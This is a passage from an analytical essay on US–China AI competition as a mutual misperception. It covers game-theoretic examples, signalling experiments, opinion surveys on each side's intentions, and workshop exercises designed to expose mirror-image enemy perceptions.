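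Suppose American officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that Beijing prefers restraint, and an 80 per cent chance that it would race even if it did. In 100 imagined cases, Beijing prefers restraint in 40 and races in 32 of those. It also races in all of the other 60. Beijing therefore races in 92 cases, and it prefers restraint in about 35 per cent of them. After seeing China race, the officials should lower their estimate that Beijing prefers restraint from 40 to about 35 per cent, which makes them only slightly more suspicious than before.

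Suppose other officials also see a 40 per cent chance that Beijing prefers restraint, but consider American intentions so plainly peaceful that they think a restrained Beijing would race from fear only 10 per cent of the time. Out of 100 cases, they would expect Beijing to race in 64 and to prefer restraint in only 4 of those, so seeing it race lowers their estimate to about 6 per cent. If Beijing keeps racing the next year and they count that as fresh evidence, their estimate will fall below 1 per cent, while the first group's will still be about 30 per cent.

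Both groups saw the same conduct and reasoned correctly from their own assumptions. They reached different conclusions about China because they disagreed about how frightening the United States looks.

Learning what the rival wants would not be enough to stop the race, either. If the first group of officials became certain that Beijing preferred restraint, they would still expect it to hold back only 20 per cent of the time, well below the threshold of 1/2. Beijing would also have to become less afraid of them before they held back. The second group, if equally certain, would expect Chinese restraint 90 per cent of the time, which is above even the 7/8 threshold. They would then hold back, and could be badly hurt if Beijing was more frightened than they thought.

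Seeing the rival hold back would be much more informative. In this example, only a government that preferred restraint would ever hold back, so one clear instance would prove that the rival prefers restraint. But the first group expects to see this just 8 per cent of the time. In practice, an ambitious government might also hold back for a while to put its rival off guard.

### Showing restraint first

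One government could break the deadlock of suspicion by holding back before it is sure of the other. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) reports a laboratory experiment that compared two strategies for dealing with an opponent, in both a prisoner's dilemma and a perceptual dilemma. One strategy was to match whatever the opponent did, and the other was to cooperate unconditionally at first and only then start matching.

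Pure matching kept participants competitive in both games, in attitudes and emotions as well as moves. Opening with unconditional cooperation led to significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. That makes sense because a player who wants mutual restraint has a reason to return it once the other side shows it, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to take advantage of it.

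The result helps a government only if it knows which game it is in. If China wanted to race while the United States held back, an American president who opened with restraint would give it what it wanted. The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed limiting that risk by starting with something less important. The first step should be small enough that a nervous but peaceful government will risk it, yet valuable enough that a hostile government would rather cheat at once than wait for a bigger chance. Kydd argued that a suitable first step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other.

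Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, at Purdue University. A computer program paired them at random for two rounds and assigned each player to be either peaceful or hostile. In the second round, a peaceful player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 33 cents if both defected, and nothing for cooperating with a defector. These amounts are evenly spaced, like 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the threshold is again 1/2. A hostile player earned $1 for defecting against a cooperator and 67 cents if both cooperated, with the other payments unchanged, which gave hostile players the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma.

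Players knew their own type but not their partner's. They were told only the odds that their partner was peaceful, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. First-round payments ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round payments. Between rounds, players saw each other's first move and guessed each other's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess.

The results supported Kydd's account of how cooperation builds trust. When the first-round stakes were lowest, peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was peaceful. When the stakes were highest, peaceful players made nearly 85 per cent of those moves, but few players risked cooperating. Pairs of peaceful players did best at intermediate stakes.

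But peaceful players cooperated much less than the theory predicts. Under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, all pairs of peaceful players should have cooperated in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the share that did so never rose much above 40 per cent. Even with high initial trust and the best stakes, it reached only 54 per cent. With low trust, 60 to 80 per cent of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes.

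Excessive suspicion seems to explain much of the shortfall. In one high-trust condition, a peaceful player could expect to earn 91 cents in total by cooperating in the first round, but only 65 by defecting. Across the conditions where cooperating in the first round made sense for them, peaceful players still defected 43 per cent of the time. Those who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

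Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced officials might do better than students. Officials can also talk to their rivals and send inspectors, which the students could not. But the students had advantages that no government has. They knew exactly what each outcome was worth and the odds of meeting a hostile partner, and they could lose at most about a dollar or two in any one game, so they had little reason to panic.

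A good first step in AI would be hard to choose. Xiao's proposed exchange of information about AI accidents would require little of a government, so even a hostile one might agree to it. Stopping the largest training runs would be much stronger evidence of good intentions, but few governments would dare to do it first. Katzke and Futerman see more hope in verification, because an attempt to build superintelligence would probably need the very largest data centres, which would make it easier to distinguish from civilian work than AI development in general is. They add that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

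### More than two players

Abraham and colleagues point out that states, companies and researchers run overlapping races with different incentives, although in their model governments direct the companies. An American administration that preferred restraint would still have to impose it on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete with one another.

With more players, it is also harder to be confident that everyone will hold back. If a government has to rely on five others and thinks each has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five will do so is about 59 per cent. That is above a threshold of 1/2 but below one of 7/8.

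A government does not always have one settled set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues note that an American party trying to keep the presidency may put the next election ahead of the country's long-term interest. Evangelista criticises theories of cooperation that treat a state as a single player and overlook domestic pressure to arm.

The two countries may also want different things and face different risks. If China is more interested in using AI than in reaching AGI, as Chan told Congress, the same payoffs cannot describe both countries. Abraham and colleagues note that being second might even be an advantage if a follower can benefit from the leader's efforts. In a situation that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leading country fears catastrophe enough to pause, but the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake the leader. Correcting misperceptions would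 not end that race, because the country behind actually prefers to keep going.

Restraint also depends on how long each side expects the competition to last. Countries that expect many more rounds can reward restraint and punish cheating, provided they can detect it. In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the ordinary returns from each round then count for more than the final prize. If officials come to think AGI is close, they have fewer chances to build trust and more to lose by waiting.

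## How far the two views really match

A perceptual dilemma exists only if each side misjudges the other. Polls asking Americans and Chinese what they think of each other's country and what they want for their own provide a partial check.

### What the two publics say

Americans have warmed to China a little. In spring 2026, 27 per cent had a favourable view of it, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026), up from 14 per cent in 2023. But 71 per cent still had an unfavourable view, as Abbe notes.

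Slightly more Americans distrust China's aims. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026), which draws on two surveys of just over a thousand adults each, 78 per cent said that China wanted to play a dominant role in the world, and only 11 per cent thought it wanted to share leadership. Majorities in both parties saw a bid for dominance, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 89 per cent of Republicans holding that view.

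Chinese respondents are just as wary of the United States. In *Threat and Opportunity*, Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) report a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults taken between late October 2025 and New Year's Day. In it, 73 per cent agreed that the United States threatened China's national security and 14 per cent disagreed. In a smaller trial survey the previous summer, 61 per cent had agreed. Most of those who saw a threat pointed to Taiwan (83 per cent) or to economics and trade (80 per cent). Only 31 per cent were worried about American political values such as democracy. American warnings about Chinese AI, by contrast, often begin with China's political system, as the NSCAI's did.

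The Chicago Council surveyed both publics in 2025, which allows a more direct comparison. *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* (Smeltz and Dong) reports the results. The American answers on world leadership date from 2023, when the Council last asked that question.

| | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| My country should be the dominant world leader | 22% | 41% |
| My country should share leadership | 66% | 48% |
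| My country should have no leadership role | 12% | 11% |
| My country is the greatest in the world | 53% | 69% |
| Cooperate with the other country when possible, limit its power when necessary | 60% | 61% |
| Mainly cooperate with it | 18% | 23% |
| Mainly limit its power | 18% | 15% |

The two publics almost completely agree on how to treat each other, but nearly twice as many Chinese as Americans want their own country to dominate. Even so, far more Americans believe China wants to dominate than Chinese people say they want it to. Those Americans could be right, because many of them were probably thinking of China's leaders, who may want things that the public does not.

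The Council does not report what Chinese respondents thought the United States wanted, so one cell of the four-cell grid has no matching number. The nearest evidence is in *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Its respondents believed that the United States was trying to contain China's development, but they still supported trade with it. In the center's survey a year earlier, respondents felt ill will toward the American government, not ordinary Americans. The Russians and Americans Bronfenbrenner studied also distinguished between a bad government and its people.

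These surveys contain little about AI, and the closest answers, which concern technology in general, do not match. In Zeller and colleagues' survey, 68 per cent of Chinese respondents said the two countries had a common interest in technological innovation, while in the Chicago Council's survey, 69 per cent of Americans said they wanted to stop US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China.

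### An imbalance measured in 2016

Abbe concludes that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China. The main evidence is survey experiments that Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published in 2024. They asked people in both countries about two imagined confrontations, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii. Respondents on each side attributed their own country's actions to defensive motives and the other's to offensive ones, as Bronfenbrenner would have predicted. But Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than American respondents judged Chinese ones.

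The experimenters collected their data in 2016, before the trade war, the pandemic and the chip controls. American opinion of China then fell steeply, and Abbe suggests the two publics may have become more alike. Since then they seem to have moved in opposite directions, with American views softening after 2023 and Chinese views hardening in late 2025. Because pollsters asked different questions in each country, nobody can say how large the gap is today.

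Chinese opinion of the United States can also improve quickly. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that 17 per cent of the 1,002 Chinese adults in the Council's 2025 telephone survey called the United States a friend. The two governments announced a tariff deal on 12 May, while the survey was under way. The figure was 13 per cent before the announcement and 20 per cent afterwards.

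An older study comes closer to testing for a perceptual dilemma. Daniel Ames and colleagues, whose 2012 paper Abbe describes, asked American adults about military activity in the South China Sea. The Americans said they preferred de-escalation, but they generally assumed that Chinese citizens would rather escalate while the United States held back. This fits the American half of Plous's pattern, but the study had no Chinese sample, so it could not test the other half.

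Surveys of specialists add little, because they also tend to cover only one side. CSIS's *Surveying the Experts* reports the views of 79 former American officials and China specialists in December 2025. None thought China saw the United States as a close partner.

### Is the race story American?

The numbers suggest that the two countries are roughly equally suspicious of each other, but not that both believe they are in the same race, which several scholars doubt. Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and means to turn victory into lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

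Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view in October 2026. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, does not talk or act as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that Washington is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. They worry that American talk of a race could persuade Beijing to start one.

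In Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, Kyle Chan said the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He meant that they take AI very seriously, but as something to spread through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, much as they did with computers and the internet. American companies, by contrast, are spending enormous sums on data centres partly because each hopes to reach AGI before the others.

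Policy documents show some of this contrast. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the two national approaches. China's AI+ programme supports industrial sectors, open models and the use of AI throughout the economy, while the White House's AI Action Plan anticipates an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. The comparison is thematic, not a systematic count of the texts' contents, and it leaves out the Chinese passages on leadership and the American ones on adoption.

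The different plans have also not produced clearly different results. Even if China is competing to spread the use of AI, it is not clearly ahead. CSIS lists three surveys of how widely people and companies use AI. In one, Chinese organisations were ahead, by 83 per cent to 65. In another, the two regions were level. In the third, from Microsoft, 26 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15 per cent of working-age Chinese.

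#### Chinese interest in AGI

China does have some interest in AGI. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) name Alibaba alongside Meta as an established company explicitly aiming for superintelligence, and they cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. The government's newest Five-Year Plan is more tentative about AGI.

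Some specialists think the idea of a race matters more in China than in the United States. David Edelman, who handled technology policy in the Obama White House, told the same podcast that people in both countries use race talk for their own purposes, but that it is "more baked into the dynamic in China", where a political and economic imperative revolves around it. He thought Americans more often used it to justify policies they had chosen for other reasons. This is almost the reverse of Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion, but Edelman was discussing competition in technology generally, while Ó hÉigeartaigh was discussing a sprint to superintelligence.

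China's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip helps to separate these two kinds of race. The Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is far better than the H20 it had cleared earlier. But according to the Chicago Council, Chinese restrictions had kept the sales from happening as of May 2026. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would want all the good chips it could get, while one that feared dependence on a rival or wanted to protect its own chipmakers might well turn them away. The episode is evidence against a Chinese sprint, but it is consistent with a long campaign for technological leadership, which home-grown chips would serve very well.

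None of this rules out a change of course or a secret programme. A Chinese company could also build something close to AGI without any official planning it, just as DeepSeek surprised many people with R1.

The American and Chinese fears therefore differ. Each side accuses the other of wanting to dominate, but only the American accusation usually involves the idea of a race to a single finish line.

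### If one side really is the aggressor

A harder objection is that two sides can make the same accusation against each other when only one is telling the truth. In 1939 Poles feared German aggression, while the German government told its people that Poland was the aggressor. Germany then invaded Poland.

Charles Baroch made this objection about the Soviet Union in a Heritage Foundation paper in June 1982. He argued that Western diplomats and journalists judged Soviet aims by the standards of ordinary Western states and overlooked Marxism-Leninism, the official ideology, which committed Soviet leaders to remaking the world. When Poland's rulers imposed martial law in December 1981 to crush the Solidarity trade union, the *Washington Post*'s Moscow correspondent wrote that Soviet motives seemed to stem from desperation and self-defence. Baroch found such fear hard to imagine in a country whose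 missiles could reach all of Western Europe.

Baroch also suspected that Moscow was encouraging the mistake. A 1978 CIA report had described a theme in Soviet propaganda that the two superpowers were much alike and that the Kremlin, too, had hawks and doves. Americans who believed this might make concessions to help the supposed doves, so the idea of a mirror image could serve Soviet interests.

The paper's logic is stronger than its predictions. Most of its evidence is quotations from critics of communism, among them the exiled novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who ridiculed the idea of factions in the Politburo and held that all its members sought world conquest. Within ten years, one of those members, Mikhail Gorbachev, had let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and the Soviet Union had broken up. Differences between Soviet leaders turned out to matter a great deal. Baroch's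 remark about missiles is also weak, because powerful people can be frightened, and Pomeroy's experiments suggest that power may even make people more fearful.

#### Does China seek dominance?

Scholars now disagree about China in much the same way. In *What Does China Want?* (2025), David Kang and co-authors write, in a line Abbe quotes, that "the vision of China that exists in Washington is dangerously wrong". They argue from Chinese speeches and articles that Beijing's aims are limited and centre on its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. Griffith University's *Half right, all wrong* similarly describes a powerful state that sees itself as vulnerable and follows "a reactive security logic" instead of a master plan for expansion.

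Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, had come to the opposite conclusion in his 2021 book *The Long Game*. He too relied heavily on Communist Party texts, but he found in them a strategy to displace the American-led order. More quotations alone are unlikely to settle the dispute, because both sides have already read much of the same material.

Critics base their case about AI on what China does as well as what it says. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, points to Chinese "smart city" systems that bring surveillance to developing countries, cheap open models that comply with party rules, and AI tools for propaganda and censorship. Drexel, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, expects these to spread authoritarian habits abroad. That could happen even if Beijing has no plan to rule the world and Chinese companies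 are only selling what they already make for the home market.

Limited aims can be dangerous too. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so its leaders could consider an attack on the island a defence of Chinese sovereignty, though the Taiwanese and most Americans would not. A reader could accept everything Kang and his co-authors say about global dominance and still fear a war over Taiwan.

#### The charge against the United States

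Chinese critics can make the same case in reverse, using quotations from American sources. Drexel heads one passage with the line "AI offers the potential promise of extending American hegemony", and considers breakaway dominance the default, often unspoken, ambition of many American leaders. He also quotes Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator, who said China was doing everything it could to dominate AI. Her answer was to ensure that "American values are the values of the world" and that Americans controlled the global AI agenda.

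Some American plans for peace assume an American victory first. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, who proposed offering China a deal on safety once it was clear that the United States would win. He reasoned that China would accept because it would have no other option. He meant the offer to be generous and included a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but a Chinese reader could easily take it as terms of surrender.

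Here again, official statements are a poor guide to public opinion. The White House has announced a race for global dominance, but only 22 per cent of Americans told the Chicago Council that they wanted their country to be the dominant leader. This offers China some reassurance only if the American public can restrain its government.

Both countries' accusations could also be accurate, and their flattering views of themselves false. *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, doubts that either country's intentions are really defensive and blames nationalism in both for much of the danger.

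Two frightened states could hold matching perceptions of each other, and so could two aggressive states, or one of each. Matching perceptions therefore do not prove that the United States and China behave alike or deserve equal blame. Judging that requires looking at what each country has done and to whom.

### A leader and a follower

The two countries are not equally strong, which is another reason to doubt the symmetry. According to CSIS, Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, the rented computing on which much AI runs. In January 2026 Tesla, the least valuable of America's seven largest technology companies, was worth more than Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi combined. China has its own strengths, including five times as many factory robots as the United States and more than twice the electricity output. But the United States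 leads in the most advanced models. Edelman put that lead at three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom you ask.

Washington can also put pressure on Beijing in ways that Beijing cannot easily match. Chan said on the Brookings podcast that the chip controls were working in the short run, because they left Chinese laboratories with less computing power and slowed their progress. China's closest equivalent is its control over rare earths, minerals that many electronics makers need. In 2025 it threatened to restrict their export, then postponed most of the restrictions as part of a trade truce.

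This gives the Chinese complaint a different basis from the American one. When Chinese officials protest about containment, they can point to rules in force. When Americans warn that China will use AI to dominate, they are mostly predicting what it would do with a lead it doesn't have. (They can also point to things China has done already, such as the surveillance of the Uyghurs and the army's purchases from private AI companies.)

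However, each country depends on the other. CSIS counts 286 Chinese companies on American stock exchanges and notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model to answer customers. Cutting those ties would hurt both countries, though not equally.

Two rivals can hold mirror-image perceptions, each thinking the other aggressive, even when one is much weaker, and ordinary people may not see the inequality. Nick Zeller, who co-wrote *Threat and Opportunity*, told an audience that the Chinese public believed it was living in "a G2 world", meaning one led by two great powers (The Star, *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war*, 2026). In the 2025 survey by Kafura and colleagues, 39 per cent of Chinese respondents thought the two countries about equal in military power, 31 per cent thought China stronger and 29 per cent thought the United States stronger. Americans divided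 into nearly equal thirds when the Council asked them which economy was more powerful.

Beliefs about power seem to affect what people want. Among Chinese respondents who thought China had the stronger economy, 25 per cent wanted mainly to limit American power, compared with 15 per cent of the whole sample. Those who thought the American economy was stronger were more inclined to cooperate. The survey cannot show which belief came first, but the pattern suggests that growing confidence in China's strength might not make Chinese people more relaxed about American power.

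Inequality between the two countries matters most in deciding which should act first. A country with a lead can give up a little of it and still be ahead, so it risks less by testing its rival's intentions than the rival would by testing the leader's. This gives the United States more opportunity to act first, but it does not make the country more to blame for the rivalry.

### What an open and a closed system reveal

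Americans argue about China in public. In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) dispute the common belief that the country has agreed about China for about a decade. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China*, 62 per cent of baby boomers but 34 per cent of Generation Z called China's rise a critical threat. A Chinese analyst can follow the debate in newspapers and congressional hearings, and watch one administration tighten chip controls and the next relax them.

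An American analyst studying Chinese views has less evidence to draw on. The Communist Party controls the press, officials seldom contradict one another openly, and the authorities often restrict or forbid opinion polls, as The Star points out. Kafura and colleagues warn that Chinese respondents live in a closed media environment and may censor themselves, but note that other organisations' surveys have found similar patterns.

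Self-censorship would distort different answers in different ways, because a nervous respondent is likely to give the official line. Official statements often describe the United States as bent on containment, so the share of respondents who called it a threat, 73 per cent, may be too high. But China's leaders also insist that they will never seek hegemony, and 41 per cent of respondents told a telephone interviewer that China should be the dominant world leader. If fear affected that figure, it probably lowered it.

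The jump in friendly feeling toward the United States after the tariff deal is hard to interpret for the same reason. People may have revised their opinion of the country when it became less threatening, or they may have noticed that the tone of the news had changed and adjusted their answers to match.

American and Chinese statements are both informative, though neither directly shows what leaders intend. A State Council plan has passed through many offices and local officials will act on it, so if it mentions AGI only in passing, that is evidence about priorities. An American senator or company executive may be speaking for no one else. Chinese documents are therefore better evidence of what the leadership has agreed to say, while American ones are better evidence of what people in and around the government disagree about.

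The two political systems also give each side a different, sound reason to distrust the other's promises. A new American president could withdraw a predecessor's promise to limit military AI, although reporters, courts and opposition politicians could expose a breach. A Chinese promise might last longer, but outsiders would have more trouble finding out whether Beijing was keeping it.

### Telling fear from greed

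Neither polls nor speeches can settle what a government wants, so judgments about its aims have to rest mostly on its actions. In *Fear Factor*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (2024) distinguishes two kinds of difficult state. A greedy state wants more than security, and the standard advice is to deter it by building up military strength, showing resolve and weakening it economically and politically. An insecure state arms because it is afraid. The same measures can frighten it further, so a government facing one has to consider the security dilemma.

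A desire for security is easy to confuse with greed. In Foreign Affairs, Glaser describes a country that enlarges its army for an extra margin of protection. A rival may think the margin excessive and see it as a sign of greed. He believes the Obama administration's "pivot to Asia," which gave the region more priority in response to China's growing military strength, had this effect.

His reasoning suggests asking of any AI policy whether a government that wanted only to be safe would have adopted it too. Such a government would have adopted many of the policies that alarm each side, so those policies provide almost no evidence of motive. China would try to make its own advanced chips whether it was frightened or ambitious, especially after Washington had cut off the supply. A frightened United States would keep its best chips from an army it might have to fight.

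Other policies are better evidence of each side's aims because they seem to go beyond what safety requires. Jake Sullivan's wish for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips set no limit, though a limited lead might have been enough to protect American forces. China's use of AI to monitor the Uyghurs doesn't respond to a foreign threat. But it shows more about how the party treats people under its rule than about what it wants from other countries, since a regime that is cruel at home can still be cautious abroad.

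Glaser also explains that fear need not lead to rivalry, because states can be quite secure if defending is easier than attacking and the means of defence add little to their power to attack. Some AI policies meet these conditions fairly well. Repairing flaws in a country's own power grid makes it safer without threatening anyone, whereas a model trained to find flaws in any power grid could also be turned on a neighbour's. A government that chose the first kind of measure where it could, even at some disadvantage to itself, would give its rival a reason to think it insecure rather than greedy.

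The test fails if the first country to build superintelligence can disarm all the others. Amadori and colleagues call belief in this outcome the dominance doctrine. A state that holds it will want the biggest possible lead even for purely defensive reasons, since second place would mean defeat, so an insecure state would behave exactly like a greedy one. Under what they call the replacement doctrine, AI changes economies enormously but does not let one country overpower the rest, so seeking an unlimited lead looks much more like greed. Drexel leans towards the second view. He thinks neither side is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony, because Chinese developers have usually trailed American ones by only months.

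A country can also have mixed motives. China may be insecure about chips and greedy about Taiwan, and the United States may fear Chinese weapons while enjoying its own technological supremacy. Glaser's distinction therefore works better for single policies than for whole countries.

Knowing about these distinctions may not make people feel safer. Bell and Quek prompted respondents to think about economic ties, nuclear weapons, how easily one can tell offensive from defensive measures, and the fact that each side frightens the other. None of these reminders did much to reduce the sense of threat between the United States and China.

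## Workshop exercises that show participants the symmetry

Bell and Quek gave their reminders to survey respondents. John Burton and Herbert Kelman, who developed the problem-solving workshop, brought members of both sides into one room, where each side could correct the other's beliefs.

### What Burton and Kelman expected

Burton called the method controlled communication and first used it in the mid-1960s, on the conflict between Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. In *Controlled Communication in the Resolution of Conflict* (1969), he compared it to casework, in which a social worker helps clients understand their own situation. A panel of social scientists controlled the discussion only by keeping it analytical. They did not judge between the parties or press them to settle.

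Kelman sat on Burton's panel for a London workshop on Cyprus in the autumn of 1966, and from the early 1970s he worked mainly on the Arab-Israeli conflict. He thought matching enemy images helped keep that conflict going. In *The Israeli-Palestinian Peace Process and Its Vicissitudes*, he wrote that after the Camp David summit failed in 2000, Israelis and Palestinians each went back to seeing the enemy as aggressive and themselves as conciliatory and defensive. Citing Bronfenbrenner, he called these "classical mirror images". Each side decided that the other would respond only to force, and the violence that followed seemed to prove both right. People also tend to avoid those they dislike, so they miss information that might change their minds.

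Kelman hoped that workshop participants would gradually notice the parallels between their own views and the enemy's, realise that the conflict had helped produce both, and begin to see how things looked from the other side.

Kelman described the workshop procedure in detail in *Pioneers in Peace Psychology*, a journal issue devoted to him (Wessells, McKay and Roe, 2010). A typical workshop had three to six members from each side and two to four facilitators. Each side first met the facilitators alone for four or five hours, and then everyone spent two and a half days together, usually at a university. There was no audience or recording, and nobody could quote a participant by name afterwards. After one side described its needs and fears, the other side had to summarise them and accept corrections. The facilitators proposed no solutions, but they could point out similarities or offer a concept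 that might help. That would be a natural time to explain what a mirror image is.

Kelman chose participants with influence at home who were already interested in a negotiated settlement, so we can learn little from his experience about how hardliners would respond. Much of that experience also comes from work with Israelis and Palestinians, who claim the same land. Rouhana's *Interactive Conflict Resolution* defines the field broadly enough to include unofficial representatives of states, but Americans and Chinese arguing about AI have far less daily contact than Israelis and Palestinians do.

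Two of the five exercises described here have been used in real conflicts. Kelman's workshops used the first half of role reversal for decades, and an American and a Chinese scholar published parallel accounts of their countries' distrust of each other in 2012. The other three, which compare grids, remove names and rank outcomes, are adapted from an army classroom, psychology experiments and opinion surveys. Nobody seems to have published a trial of any of the five on AI policy.

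### Comparing two grids

The American and Chinese teams go to separate rooms, each with a blank copy of the four-cell grid and about half an hour. Everyone writes down a few entries alone before the team discusses them, so that the most senior person doesn't decide the team's answers. Each team then fills in all four cells, including the two that describe how the other side sees things, and notes the fact or document behind every entry.

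The facilitator hangs the two grids side by side. Each cell contains one team's own view and the other team's guess at it. The facilitator starts with the guesses and asks the team being described, "Would you sign this?" If the team would not, it says what wording it would sign. The facilitator asks what the two grids have in common only after each team has corrected the guesses about it.

Participants should learn where they misjudged the other side, and they may notice that both teams described themselves in much the same flattering terms. Guessing at the other side's entries is perspective-taking, or imagining how things look to someone else, while asking for corrections is perspective-seeking. Abbe, who recommends the grid as a check on bias, considers perspective-seeking essential between competitors because imagination alone can backfire.

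The exercise fails most easily when entries are vague. If both teams write "wants peace and security" about themselves, the entries match, but so would those of almost any two countries. The facilitator should ask for an act, a date or a sentence from a document. People may also soften their guesses out of politeness when they know the other team will read them. Collecting the first round anonymously helps.

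### Stating the other side's case

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who studied arms races and the prisoner's dilemma, distinguished three kinds of conflict in his 1960 book *Fights, Games, and Debates*. In a fight people try to harm an opponent, in a game to outwit one, and in a debate to convince one. Rapoport thought debaters usually fail because an opponent who feels threatened stops listening. He borrowed a remedy from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, which scholars quoted in *Rogerian argument* describe as restating a counterpart's views "to his or her satisfaction".

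For an AI workshop the steps would be:

1. One team presents its case for five minutes. The other team may ask what something means but may not argue.
2. A member of the listening team states the case back, without phrases such as "you claim".
3. The presenting team accepts the statement or corrects it, and the speaker tries again.
4. The listening team says under what conditions the case would be right.
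5. The teams change places.

The fourth step is what Rapoport called finding the region of validity. Few statements are false under all conditions. "The sun doesn't set in June" is false in Beijing but true north of the Arctic Circle. An American who rejects the Chinese charge that chip controls are meant to contain China could say that the charge would be right if Washington kept the controls even after inspectors had shown that no chips were reaching the Chinese army. This answer states what would count as evidence for the charge without agreeing with it. The facilitator should send back an answer like "It would be right if we were evil," because it doesn't identify any such evidence.

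Rapoport had a further step, the assumption of similarity, in which each debater recognises how similar the opponent is to them. It is better to leave this step out of a US–China workshop, since assuming that the other side thinks as you do is mirror-imaging. An opponent of Rapoport's raised a similar objection in *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), doubting that Americans and Soviets had "a similar psyche" or that both wanted to settle their conflict. He also complained that Rapoport had broken his own principles when commenting on the opponent's work. He was not a neutral judge, but his complaint is a fair warning that the principles are hard to follow in the middle of an argument.

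The presenting team can spoil the exercise by rejecting every restatement of its case, or by accepting the first one to get it over with. The facilitator can limit the speaker to three attempts, after which the team dictates the sentence it wants. If the team accepts too quickly, the facilitator can ask it to name one thing the speaker left out. Participants working in a second language are at a disadvantage throughout, so everyone should be able to speak in their own language. Some people will restate a case very well only because they want to attack it better.

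### Reading passages with the names removed

This exercise uses eight cards, each with a passage of about sixty words in English and Chinese. Four passages come from American strategies and four from Chinese ones. The facilitator removes dates and replaces the names of countries, agencies and programmes with neutral words such as "our country" and "the ministry". Participants work alone, rating each passage from 1 (not at all hostile) to 7 (very hostile). They then sort the cards into American and Chinese before seeing the answers.

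Some passages really are hard to tell apart, among them the State Council's and the NSCAI's remarks on first-mover advantages.

The exercise is most useful when someone has sorted a card wrongly. Suppose an American participant thought a passage was Chinese and rated it 6, then learns that it is American. The facilitator asks, "Would you still give it a 6?" A participant who stays at 6 was judging the words, but one who now wants to give it a 3 has judged the same words differently according to who wrote them, as Oskamp's students did in the 1960s when they judged actions.

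If Americans put the most hostile cards in the Chinese pile, the facilitator should not conclude from that alone that they hold a double standard, because they may have good reasons to expect harsher language from Beijing. A high score can also be luck. Someone who knows that four of the eight cards are American and sorts them at random will get at least six right about 24 per cent of the time. The facilitator needs to combine several participants' results to judge whether the group can tell the documents apart.

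Whoever chooses the passages could produce almost any result. Four gentle Chinese paragraphs about fisheries and four American ones about weapons would make China look harmless, and the opposite selection would do the same for the United States. The facilitator should therefore set a selection rule in advance and tell everyone what it is. The rule could be to take the opening paragraph of each strategy and the paragraph that deals most directly with the armed forces. Alternatively, each team could choose two passages it finds alarming from the other country's documents and two it considers typical from its own.

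Almost all specialists will recognise some passages, such as the 2030 goals or the call for a Manhattan Project, and disguising these well enough would mean rewriting them. Participants can mark any card they recognise so that the facilitator leaves it out of the count. Passages from ministry plans are less familiar than those from national strategies, and adding a few cards from British or Japanese documents makes guessing harder. A room full of experts may still recognise nearly everything, so the exercise is better suited to students, business people and officials from other fields.

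Countries can also use similar words but act very differently. At best, participants learn that they can't infer a country's intentions from the tone of its strategy.

### Parallel accounts of the same events

The best-known US–China example is *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (2012), by Kenneth Lieberthal, who had worked on the National Security Council, and Wang Jisi of Peking University, one of China's leading specialists on the United States. Each wrote an account of how his own government saw the other, and neither changed a word of the other's account, according to Brookings, which published the report. They wrote the analysis and recommendations together.

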